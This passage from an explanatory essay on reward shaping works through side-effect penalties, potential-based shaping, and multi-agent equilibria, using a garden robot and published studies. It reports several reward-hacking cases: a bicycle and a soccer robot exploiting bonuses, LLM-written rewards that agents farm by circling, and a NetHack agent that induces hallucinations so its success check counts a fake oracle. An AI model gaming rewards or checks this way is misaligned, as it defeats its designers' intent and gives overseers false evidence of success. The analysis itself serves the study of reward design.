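The penalty can still affect learning. As with the penalty of 2, the first step onto the bed lowers the robot's estimate for that step below its estimate for the untried path. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will walk round from then on, and someone watching would think the penalty was large enough. But if it sometimes explores at random, it will eventually learn that crossing is worth 8.5 and go back to crossing the bed.

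Whether 0.5 is too small depends on what the gardener wants. If the flowers are cheap to replace and a penalty of 0.5 matches the damage, the robot is right to cross when the shortcut saves more than 0.5. The penalty then acts as a fine, and it still affects the robot's choice when the shortcut saves less. With γ at 0.95, for example, crossing saves 0.475, so the robot walks round. If the gardener wants the robot to keep off the flowers however much the shortcut saves, the penalty has to work as a prohibition, and 0.5 is too small for that.

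Krakovna and colleagues want a penalty closer to a fine. They compare an agent that could break a vase by taking a shortcut with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much it was worth. They therefore want β to be above the critical weight for the vase, so that the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut, but below the critical weight for the eggs, so that it doesn't outweigh the large gain from the omelette.

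To choose β in their experiments, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a separate performance measure, which represented what the designer really wanted and which the agent never saw. This method works in a small test world where someone has already specified such a measure, but a designer who lacks one has to find β some other way.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes an upper limit on what an agent can earn from its task, and no limit on the penalty, so that the agent won't accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain. The garden already has such a limit, because only the goal earns a reward, and that reward is 10. Crossing returns 9, and the worst alternative, never arriving, returns 0. A penalty above 9 therefore rules out crossing, however long the path becomes.

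According to *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on agents that avoid large side effects, too high a weight leaves the agent doing nothing, while too low a weight may allow a large unintended impact. The review describes choosing the weight as an open problem even when the measure of impact is correct.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) ran into both problems in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is a grid game in which patterns of "living" cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a marked place and 1 for each unwanted red cell it removes. Green patterns don't count towards the score, and the test is whether the agent leaves them alone. In some training runs, the agent also lost λ points for every cell it changed from its starting state, and got them back only if it restored the cell.

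They found that λ = 1 seemed a good compromise between performance and safety, although safety was still quite poor. The scoring may explain why. At λ = 1, an agent that destroys two green cells to place one living cell still has a net gain of 1, so the penalty is below its critical weight wherever there is no comparably quick way to place that cell without damage. With larger penalties, the agents tended to do nothing and never finished.

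In another SafeLife task, the agent only had to find the exit. Even mild penalties almost completely prevented it from doing so, without making it any safer. This doesn't show that the penalties were below their critical weight, because the agent often failed without a penalty too, and the behaviour of an agent that hasn't learned its task is little evidence of which policy is optimal.

### Harm that also ruins the task

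A penalty can be large and still leave the optimal policy unchanged if causing the harm already makes the robot do worse at its task. Suppose the flowerbed is so muddy that a robot stepping onto it gets stuck for good. Crossing now returns 0 and walking round returns 8.1. A penalty of 2 for stepping onto the bed lowers the return from crossing to −2, but walking round is the best route with or without the penalty.

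In this garden, the penalty helps the robot learn. Without it, a robot that gets stuck receives no reward, and its estimate for stepping onto the bed stays at zero, the same as for a route it has never tried. With the penalty, the first attempt lowers that estimate, which favours trying the path next.

If someone drains the bed, crossing returns 9 without the penalty and 7 with it. The reward function is the same, but the penalty now changes which route is best.

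The safety requirement of Berducci and colleagues also agrees with the task. A crash ends the episode before the car can earn the 1 for completing the lap, so the base reward alone makes crashing a bad policy. The potential only has to help the car learn this sooner. If a car could scrape along the wall and still finish, the base reward would not rule out scraping, and adding a potential-based term would not change that.

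SafeLife contains both kinds of situation. Even agents trained without a penalty occasionally act safely "when safety aligns with their goals", as Wainwright and Eckersley put it, and on some easy levels many agents complete the task without disturbing the green cells. On other levels, the easiest way to the exit is through a fragile green pattern, while a yellow pattern that would grow back is harder to cross, so an agent that maximises its reward destroys the green pattern. A side-effect penalty could change the best policy on these levels even if it made no difference on the easy ones.

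Sometimes a norm fits only part of the task. In Neufeld's Pac-Man experiments, agents trained with a penalty for eating ghosts won more games. A win scores 1,000 points more than a loss, so the extra wins added about 135 points per game. But the agents lost about 142 points per game by eating fewer ghosts, so their average score hardly changed.

### Guaranteed and accidental invariance

A potential-based term leaves the optimal policies unchanged because of its form, whatever the task reward and the environment. Jenner and colleagues compare it to a conservative force in physics. Gravity is such a force because the energy needed to lift a box to a shelf depends on the height of the shelf, whatever route the box takes. A penalty of 0.5 on the dry flowerbed, or of 2 on the muddy one, leaves the best route unchanged only because of the numbers in that garden, and the same penalty could change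 the best route if the garden were different.

The table compares the returns for four reward functions before and after someone drains the bed.

| Added term | Crossing, muddy | Walking round, muddy | Crossing, drained | Walking round, drained | Best route, drained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | Crossing |
| Potential of −2 on the bed | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | Crossing |
| Plain penalty of 0.5 | −0.5 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.1 | Crossing |
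| Plain penalty of 2 | −2 | 8.1 | 7 | 8.1 | Walking round |

If the robots train in the muddy garden until they have learned the best route, all four will walk round the bed, because all four reward functions make that route the best. Their trainers could watch thousands of perfect trips in muddy gardens and still not know which reward function a robot had learned from, or whether it contained a norm at all. They would see a difference only in a garden where the task reward favours trampling. Once each robot had learned the best route there under its own reward function, only the last would keep off the flowers.

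Good behaviour in a dry garden is better evidence, but still not conclusive. A robot with a penalty of 0.5 may walk round only because it hasn't yet learned that crossing earns more reward. The race cars drove more smoothly even though their designers had proved, under certain assumptions, that the comfort term couldn't stop jerky driving from being optimal.

Bad behaviour is also ambiguous, because it can come from the reward or from the learning. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute some of the damage in SafeLife to mistakes by agents that had learned imperfectly, although they think the larger cause was that the rewards often didn't favour safety.

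A designer can tell from the formula, without training a robot, that the potential of −2 won't protect the flowers, however the garden is changed. The two plain penalties have the same form, so to tell which of them will work, the designer also has to know how much a robot could gain by trampling the flowers in the places where it will be used.

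## When a learning aid acts as a norm

A designer can also make the reverse mistake, adding a term meant only to help learning that changes which behaviour is best. Such mistakes prompted the policy invariance theorem. In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based.

### A circling bicycle and a soccer robot that never shoots

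The best-known bug is Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle, which rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the goal lies outside such a circle, the bicycle gets closer to it for half of every lap. It earns reward for 40 to 100 metres of progress (the diameter of the circle) and then rides back without penalty.

Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a numerical example. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. To help the agent, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1, and the agent can collect more than the 100 at the goal by repeating the trip enough times. Klassen's repair gives the successive states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move back then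 subtracts the 3 that the move forward added, so the round trip gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Parr describes a soccer robot that earns a reward for scoring and a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score.

To see how this can be the best policy, suppose the robot is standing at the ball with γ at 0.9. It can shoot, which earns 10 and ends the game, or tap the ball, which earns 2. After a tap it needs one step to get back to the ball, so it can tap every second step. Tapping forever returns

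2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

which is more than 10. The robot doesn't need to look that far ahead to put off shooting. If it taps once and shoots two steps later, it gets 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, which already beats shooting now. When it is back at the ball it faces the same choice again, and again one more tap is better.

If the designer gave the bonus only for the first tap, the robot would eventually score, but it would still tap first and shoot two steps late. Either way, shooting at once is the best choice only if the bonus is below 1.9. With γ at 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.2, because the robot loses less by waiting when future rewards are discounted less. Parr says such rewards are hard to balance, and here the safe size depends on the discount factor and on how quickly the robot can get back to the ball. A coach who wanted a robot to keep possession above all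 else could have used the same bonus on purpose.

### Leaving out the discount

Designers who do use potentials can still get the details wrong. Parr notes that people sometimes skip the discount factor in the shaping term and add Φ(s') − Φ(s). This can be split into two parts:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The part in brackets is correct shaping, and the rest is an ongoing reward. After every move, the agent receives a fixed share of the potential of its current state (a tenth when γ is 0.9), and no later term cancels this reward.

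The mistake is easy to miss because the shortened term looks balanced. For problems without a discount, Parr suggests testing whether the added rewards around any closed loop sum to zero. The shortened term passes this test. With a potential of 5 on the flowerbed, the robot gains 5 when it steps on and loses 5 when it steps back. But a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later loss at only 4.5, so the loop gives it a net gain of 0.5.

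The standing reward can change which route is best. Suppose the designer gives the bed a potential of 5, both path states a potential of 9, and the start and goal a potential of 0. If the shaping term includes the discount γ, crossing returns 9 and walking round returns 8.1, the same as without shaping. If the designer leaves γ out, crossing returns 5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9.5 and walking round returns 9 + 0 + 0.81 × (10 − 9) = 9.81, so the missing γ makes the robot keep off the flowers.

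The robot could just as well settle on the flowers. If the bed has a potential of 12, the shortened term gives a reward of 12 for stepping onto it, and the last move gives 10 − 12 = −2. Crossing returns 12 − 1.8 = 10.2, while standing on the flowers forever returns 12. With the correct term, standing there would return 0, because the robot would lose 1.2 on every further step. A discount factor closer to 1 does not fix the shortened version. The share of the potential given at each step gets smaller, but the agent values later steps more, so staying on the bed is still worth 12.

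Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep every potential at or below 0.9 in tasks where the goal earns 1. Their shaping term includes the discount, and they set the limit to keep the reward for the last move positive, so that the agent has an incentive to finish. The same limit would stop a robot with the shortened term from settling on the bed. It wouldn't prevent the change of route in the earlier example, where all the potentials were already below the goal reward of 10.

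### A potential on the final state

The theorem also requires the potential to be zero wherever the task ends. This may seem odd to a designer who thinks of the potential as a score for how good a state is, since the goal seems to deserve the highest score.

Suppose a robot is one move away from two places where its task can end, with rewards of 10 and 9. The designer leaves a potential of 0 on the first and 2 on the second. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, moving to the second place now earns 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 10.8, so the robot chooses the worse ending. Any potential above about 1.11 on the second place would have the same effect. Grześ gives a more extreme example, in which one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Their shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1000γ, so the agent chooses the ending with no reward whenever γ is above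 10/99, or about 0.1.

A nonzero potential on the final state acts as a preference about how episodes end. For example, if the potential measures closeness to the goal, a crash right beside the goal earns more shaping reward than a crash halfway there.

The error of leaving a potential on the goal does no harm if every episode ends in the same place and there is no discount. In Klassen's example, the goal has a potential of 9, but every completed ride ends with the same extra 9, so the best route stays the best. In the garden, where there is a discount, a potential on the goal acts like a larger reward for reaching it. A potential of 15 adds 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which makes the goal worth 23.5 instead of 10. Crossing the bed is still the best route, as it was before. But if the reward also includes a penalty for trampling the flowers, the larger goal reward can outweigh that penalty.

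### Step costs that cancel a norm

Suppose the reward includes the flowerbed penalty of 2, but the robot wastes a lot of time wandering during training, so somebody adds a penalty for every step. This is a common way to make an agent finish faster, and the person who adds it isn't thinking about the flowerbed. But walking round the flowerbed takes one more step than crossing it, so that route incurs one more step penalty.

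| Cost per step | Crossing | Walking round | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8.1 | Walking round |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.745 | Walking round |
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.39 | Walking round |
| 1.5 | 4.15 | 4.035 | Crossing |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.68 | Crossing |

The best route switches to crossing the flowerbed when the step cost c rises above about 1.36, because the step cost raises the critical weight of the norm from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.81c. At a step cost of 1.5, the flowerbed penalty would have to be above 2.115 to keep the robot off the flowers, but it is only 2. The reward still includes the penalty, and the robot incurs it on every trip across the flowers.

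A careful designer could have tested the step cost on the task reward alone and found nothing wrong. Without the norm penalty, crossing is the best route at every step cost because it is shorter. The step cost does harm only when the reward also includes the norm.

A step cost is the terminal-state error in another form. A step cost of 1.5 is the same as a potential of 15 in every state, including the goal. If the designer set the goal's potential to zero, the last move would add −15 instead of −1.5. This penalty would be discounted more on the longer route, which would make up for the extra step's cost, and walking round would again be better by 1.1.

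A reward for every step, by contrast, encourages the robot to delay finishing. In the garden without the penalty, at 1.2 per step, the robot gets a return of 11.28 for crossing and 12 for never finishing. In Parr's version of the bicycle story, a bonus for balancing may add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm instead described a reward for riding towards the goal, but the bonus in Parr's version would also produce the wrong behaviour.

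### A moral reward shifted below zero

A moral reward can also make an agent go round in circles. In *ME*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to choose a route for dropping emergency aid over a disaster area, represented as a 20-by-20 grid of squares. To avoid inventing moral values by hand, they took them from a statistical model that predicts deaths, people affected and financial damage from a place's population, area and GDP. They multiplied the three predictions to measure how badly each square needs help.

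If the drone earned this amount for each square it entered, it could keep circling over the places in greatest need and never finish its route. To prevent this, Rigley and colleagues subtract the highest value on the map from every square's value. The drone then earns 0 for entering the neediest square, less than 0 for entering any other, and 50 for reaching the end of its route.

For comparison, they also set rewards by hand. Their best attempt gave 10 for a disaster hotspot, 100 for the end of the route and −1 for any other square. With their discount factor of 0.96, a drone that keeps moving on and off a hotspot collects (10 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96²), or about 115. If nothing else ends the flight, this is more than the 100 it would get by finishing the route on its next move.

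The shift removes this incentive, but it also penalises every square the drone crosses, which can discourage helpful detours. Suppose a needy square is worth 3 and an ordinary one is worth 1, and ignore the discount. A direct flight over two ordinary squares earns 2, while a detour over three ordinary squares and a needy one earns 6. After subtracting 3 from every square, the direct flight earns −4 and the detour −6, so the drone no longer has a reason to help. Whether this happens on a real map depends on how much the squares differ.

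Potential-based shaping would also have stopped the circling, but only by making the moral reward the same for every route. A moral reward has to favour some routes over others, so it needs a different remedy. One possibility is to reward only the first visit to each needy square, as Krakovna and colleagues apply the penalty for a broken vase only when it breaks.

### Rewards written by language models

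Most reward shaping in practice still uses bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 for picking up a key, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Parr, by contrast, says that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. Wang and colleagues study bonuses written by a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments. The model reads a description of a task and writes a short program that computes the reward. Wang and colleagues state that these rewards carry no guarantee of policy invariance. The programs don't have to include the discount, and they may add other components, such as penalties for standing still.

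Many of the tasks are small grid worlds. In one, called DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated programs gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to collect it by walking in circles. It succeeded in about 5 per cent of its attempts. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding". The bicycle agent had failed in the same way 28 years earlier.

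They also tried sending the program back to the language model for up to three revisions, with the results of a short training run and a diagnosis of what might be wrong. The table shows how often the agents succeeded by the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | First program | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 by 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
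| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

On the last two tasks, the agents did better without any help. The figures can't show whether the added reward had changed the best policy there or had only made it harder to learn. (The gains from revision are not purely due to the diagnosis either, because the revised programs also benefited from general advice on mistakes to avoid.)

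The diagnosis includes an alarm for rewards that distract the agent, which goes off when the average reward in the short run is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent. At 0.02 per step forward, an agent reaches 0.5 in 25 steps. But an agent that has learned the first half of a task can also set off the alarm, because it too has a high reward and a low success rate. In a test with three runs per version, the success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent when Wang and colleagues removed the alarm, which suggests that it had been causing the language model to rewrite good programs. They describe the alarm as a rule of thumb, not as proof.

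Müller and Kudenko use AI judgements while keeping the guarantee of policy invariance. They show a small vision-language model two pictures from a simulated robot task and ask which is closer to the goal. They use many such answers to train a function that scores any picture, and they use the score as a potential, set to zero at the end of the task. Some of the model's answers are wrong, but as long as the conditions of the theorem hold, these errors can at worst slow the robot's learning.

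### Motif and the hallucinated oracle

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard it can be to decide whether an added reward changed the optimum. The researchers trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play. The researchers turned its choices into a reward and added it to the task reward. They reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in a game, to stop agents from chasing the same message repeatedly.

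In the hardest task, the agent earned 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents that learned from both rewards succeeded in about 30 per cent of games, but they almost never went below the first level. They had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, then kill and eat it, which causes hallucinations. Other monsters then change their appearance, and if the agent stayed near one without attacking, that monster might eventually look like the oracle. The program that checked for success counted this as finding the oracle.

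Klissarov and colleagues call the phenomenon "misalignment by composition", which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges from a sum of rewards when optimising each one alone leads to aligned behaviour. The soccer robot seems similar, since its reward for scoring worked well until someone added the bonus for touching the ball.

Unlike the soccer robot, which gave up goals in exchange for taps, the NetHack agent collected the full task reward of 50, because that reward was already given for a hallucinated oracle. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick, but it might have if it had learned the game well enough. Klissarov and colleagues say that the added reward gave the agent new capabilities, which it could use to exploit the task reward. On that account, Motif did what a learning aid is supposed to do, and the fault lay in the task reward. A potential-based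 term that taught the same skills might have led to the same result. The theorem would not have prevented this, since it preserves whatever policies are optimal for the task reward, including those that exploit its loopholes.

Another result complicates this reading. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The task reward was the same, so the added reward clearly influenced the agent's final behaviour. It may have changed which policy was optimal, or only what the agent discovered first. NetHack is far too large for anyone to check by computing the optimal policy.

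### Is an unintended preference a norm?

A badly designed learning aid can have the same effect on the optimal policy as a norm. The tapping bonus makes shooting non-optimal, just as a rule against shooting would. A missing discount factor can protect a gardener's flowers as well as a penalty would, at least until somebody corrects the formula.

Even so, it seems wrong to call the tapping bonus a norm. People can usually give reasons for a norm and would object if someone broke it, whereas nobody thought that soccer robots ought to tap the ball forever. The definition of a normative term as one that somebody *intends* to rule out behaviour reflects this. The distinction matters in practice because it determines how to fix a term. The right response to the tapping bonus is to remove it or turn it into potential-based shaping, but either change would stop the flowerbed penalty from having its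 intended effect. A programmer who finds an unexplained −2 in a reward function can work out its effect on the best policy, but has to ask someone whether that effect was wanted.

Some rewards fall between a learning aid and a norm. Klissarov and colleagues report that agents trained with Motif were less likely to kill their pet, though the researchers hadn't written a rule about pets. Llama 2, whose preferences shaped the reward, had learned from human writing and human feedback, so it had presumably picked up some ordinary human attitudes. Most people would approve of the result, but because nobody chose it, a new set of instructions could remove it without anyone noticing.

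People can also come to endorse an effect later. Suppose the designer meant the bonus of 1 for stepping onto the path only as a hint, but the gardener notices that it is helping the flowers and asks the designer to keep it for that reason. The bonus is now a normative term, although the number in the program is the same. It is a poor one, because the designer didn't choose its size with the flowers in mind. If the path becomes one move longer, walking round returns 1 + 7.29 = 8.29, which is less than the 9 for crossing the bed, so the robot crosses the bed again.

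## Several learning agents: shaping that selects a convention

The garden stays the same while the robot learns to cross it, but a second learning robot keeps changing its behaviour in response to the first.

Suppose two robots walking toward each other meet on the path, and each must step to its own left or right. If both step left or both step right, they pass, and each gets a return of 8.1. Otherwise they collide, and each gets 0. Neither side is better in itself, because each robot does best by matching the other's choice.

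Researchers who study several agents therefore usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead of an optimal policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. "Both keep left" is an equilibrium here, and so is "both keep right". There is also an unstable equilibrium in which each robot picks a side at random. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the agents.

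### The same equilibria, but not the same outcome

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem. Policy invariance applies to that problem, so shaping doesn't change the agent's best responses to the others. The agents can have different potentials, and some can have none.

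In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved the same result and its converse, that any added term outside the potential-based form changes the equilibrium in some game. Their example adapts the three-state construction of Ng and colleagues by adding players whose choices make no difference.

With one agent, a potential affects how long learning takes but not what the agent finally learns, provided it explores enough. With several agents, it can also affect which convention they settle on. Suppose the designer puts a potential of 5 on the left-hand side of the path. A robot that steps left gains 4.5 immediately, before it has learned anything about passing. Both robots soon favour the left, find that they pass safely, and have no reason to change. With the potential on the right, they would probably have settled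 on the right. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that separate potential terms for each agent preserve "the set, not the selection" of equilibria.

### When a bad potential does lasting damage

Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game for two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a coordination state. In the coordination state, each agent picks one of two actions. They receive 10 if the actions match and −10 if they differ. The three equilibria are the safe option and matching on either action.

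Matching gives a reward of 10, only 1 more than the safe option, and a mismatch gives −10. If the agents match with probability p, entering the coordination state has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds 9 only when p is above 0.95. Early in training, the agents match about half the time, so the safe option looks much better.

The experiment compared four groups of agents, each over 100 runs of 100,000 games:

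- Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72 per cent of the time.
- With a potential that rose on the way to a match, they ended up matching 100 per cent of the time.
- With a potential that rose on the way to a mismatch, they never ended up matching. They settled on the safe option.
- With plain bonuses of 10 for entering the coordination state and 30 for a mismatch, they learned to mismatch.

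The bad potential steered the agents towards mismatches early on, and the first agent learned to avoid the coordination state, so they permanently lost the extra 1 point. The potential couldn't make them settle on a mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium.

The plain bonuses changed the game itself. A mismatch now gave a total reward of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, a match gave 10 + 10 = 20, and the safe option still gave 9, so mismatching became an equilibrium, and the best one for both agents.

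### Leading and following in a prisoner's dilemma

Two players of a prisoner's dilemma each choose to cooperate or defect. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and no potential can produce cooperation.

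But these players met for 40,000 rounds and remembered the previous one, so a player could make its cooperation depend on what the other had done. The Pavlov strategy, for example, cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. A player that defects against Pavlov gets 4 instead of 3, but if it then follows Pavlov itself, both players defect in the next round and it gets 1 instead of 3. With γ at 0.9, the two rounds are worth 4 + 0.9 = 4.9, compared with 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 for cooperating in both, so defecting lowers the player's return by 0.8.

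Babes and colleagues checked all 16 deterministic strategies with one round of memory. Three of them are best responses to themselves after every possible history, and of these, Pavlov has by far the highest average payoff. They therefore took their potentials from the long-run value of each state when both players use Pavlov. Without random exploration, this value is 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 after a round in which the players made the same choice, and 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 after a round in which they differed.

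Suppose both players have just cooperated. If they cooperate again, the shaping term is 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3, so each player's combined reward is 3 − 3 = 0. If one defects, its shaping term is 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −4.8 and its combined reward is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8. The shaped agent immediately receives 0.8 less for defecting than for cooperating, whereas a plain learner can find out that defecting is worse only in later rounds, and only if its partner retaliates.

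Babes and colleagues put the potentials into the agent as starting estimates, which has the same effect. They tested four strategies against a plain Q-learner and against a player that always cooperates. The table gives the average payoffs per round at the end of training, over 1,000 runs. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last choice.

| Strategy | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Against an unconditional cooperator: median |
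|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |
| Always cooperate | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 3.000 |

The medians for the two learners are almost equal. Plain Q-learners often learned to cooperate without shaping, and shaping mainly helped in runs that would otherwise have gone badly. Babes and colleagues describe the shaped agent's payoff as around 3 at every percentile, although one of the values is 2.253. They also say the result is sensitive to the learning rates. If the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to the partner instead of leading it to cooperate.

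Against the unconditional cooperator, the shaped agent learned to defect and did as well as the unshaped one. Defecting forever against this player returns 40 and cooperating returns 30, and the potentials don't change the difference of 10. Babes and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted an agent that could lead an adaptive partner and also make the most of a fixed one. It would be a failure if the goal were to teach the agent not to exploit others.

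The always-cooperating player earned about 0.1 because the Q-learner learned to exploit it. Babes and colleagues included it because careless shaping can produce such an agent. Suppose a designer adds 1.5 to the reward each time the agent cooperates. Against a cooperator, the agent now gets 4.5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting; against a defector, it gets 1.5 and 1. Cooperating therefore gives the higher reward in each round, whatever the partner does. The bonus fully achieves a norm of unconditional cooperation, but it leaves the agent with a very low task payoff when its partner exploits it.

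### Adding the other player's payoff

Another way to encourage cooperation is to add the other player's payoff to the agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call an agent prosocial if it gives weight to its partner's payoff. The same added term can have different effects in different games.

The table shows one player's payoff and the sum of both players' payoffs in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and a single round of a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

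| Game | Partner's choice | Own payoff: cooperate / stag | Own payoff: defect / hare | Sum: cooperate / stag | Sum: defect / hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | **4** | **6** | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 0 | **1** | **4** | 2 |
| Stag hunt | Stag | **4** | 3 | **8** | 3 |
| Stag hunt | Hare | 0 | **3** | 3 | **6** |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the added term changes the best choice from defecting to cooperating, whatever the partner does. If both players receive the term, the only equilibrium moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the term acts as a norm. This requires a large enough weight on the partner's payoff. If that payoff counts w times as much as one's own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 4, so w must be above 1/3. The same threshold applies when the partner defects.

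In the stag hunt, adding the partner's payoff doesn't change the better choice in either row or the equilibria in which both hunters make the same choice. It changes how confident a hunter must be that its partner will go for the stag. A hunter who cares only about its own payoff should go for the stag if 4p is at least 3, where p is the chance that its partner does too, so p must be at least 3/4. When the hunter adds its partner's payoff, the stag is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) and the hare is worth 3p + 6(1 − p), so the threshold falls to 3/8. A hunter who thinks its partner is equally likely to do either would choose the hare without the added term and the stag with it.

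In this stag hunt, the added term therefore acts much like shaping, because it helps the learners reach an equilibrium that already existed. Once both hunters reliably go for the stag, the designer could remove the term and neither hunter would have a reason to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the added term would make defecting the best choice again.

But the resemblance to shaping depends on the payoffs. Suppose a lone stag hunter gets 2, while a hare hunter gets 3.5 if the partner hunts stag and 2.5 if both hunt hare. This is still a stag hunt, because both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria when the hunters care only about themselves. But if the partner hunts hare, the two hunters' payoffs add up to 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 for choosing stag and 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 for choosing hare. Both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium when each hunter maximizes this sum, so the added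 term changes which choices are best.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in stag hunts, making either player care more about its partner's payoff widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting the stag. In their experiments on a two-player stag hunt with one choice per round, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. A single prosocial agent helped little in a grid version where the stag chases the nearer hunter. While exploring at random, the chased hunter tends to run into the stag without its partner, so even a prosocial hunter learns to avoid it. In larger groups, the effect depended on who played with whom. One prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly improved the group's chances of hunting the stag together, but it had little influence in a group of five where everyone played with everyone.

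In one game, five players each chose an effort level, and the lowest effort determined the success of the whole project. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. Low effort can persist because, when everyone else makes little effort, a player who works harder doesn't improve the project. The extra effort reduces that player's payoff and therefore the group's total.

They also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if only one player counts both payoffs, it will cooperate while its partner defects. It gets 0 and its partner gets 4, the same outcome that the careless bonus produced.

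A road toll also changes the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán describes drivers who choose between a road that always costs 1 and a road that costs the fraction of drivers using it. The second road costs less until everybody is on it, so everybody takes it, at a cost of 1 each. If half the drivers took each road, the average cost would be (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A toll on the second road equal to the fraction of drivers using it produces this split, because that road then costs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the other. Garrido-Merchán classifies the toll as reward shaping that is not potential-based. Potential-based shaping couldn't produce the even split, since the split is not an equilibrium without the toll.

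### Rewards that depend on reputation

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe their method, LR2, as reward shaping. It has 400 agents on a grid, each playing a social dilemma with its four neighbours. After each round, the neighbours rate the agent as good or bad, and a running average of these ratings gives it a reputation P between 0 and 1. The agents learn how to rate their neighbours as well as how to play. An agent's reward is

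βr + (1 − β)Pr

where r is its payoff from the game and β is a weight between 0 and 1. An agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff, and one with the worst reputation keeps only the share β. The added term is therefore −(1 − β)(1 − P)r, a tax on the earnings of agents with bad reputations. Nothing later refunds the tax, so it isn't potential-based. (It also reduces losses, so an agent losing points to defectors loses less if its reputation is bad.)

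One of their prisoner's dilemmas gives a player 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.3 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.3 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose, as an idealisation, that every cooperator has a reputation of 1 and every defector 0. With β at 0.6, defecting against a cooperator earns 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, which is less than the 1 for cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Cooperating with a defector still earns −0.3, compared with 0 for defecting, so mutual defection is an equilibrium too, and the reputation reward has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

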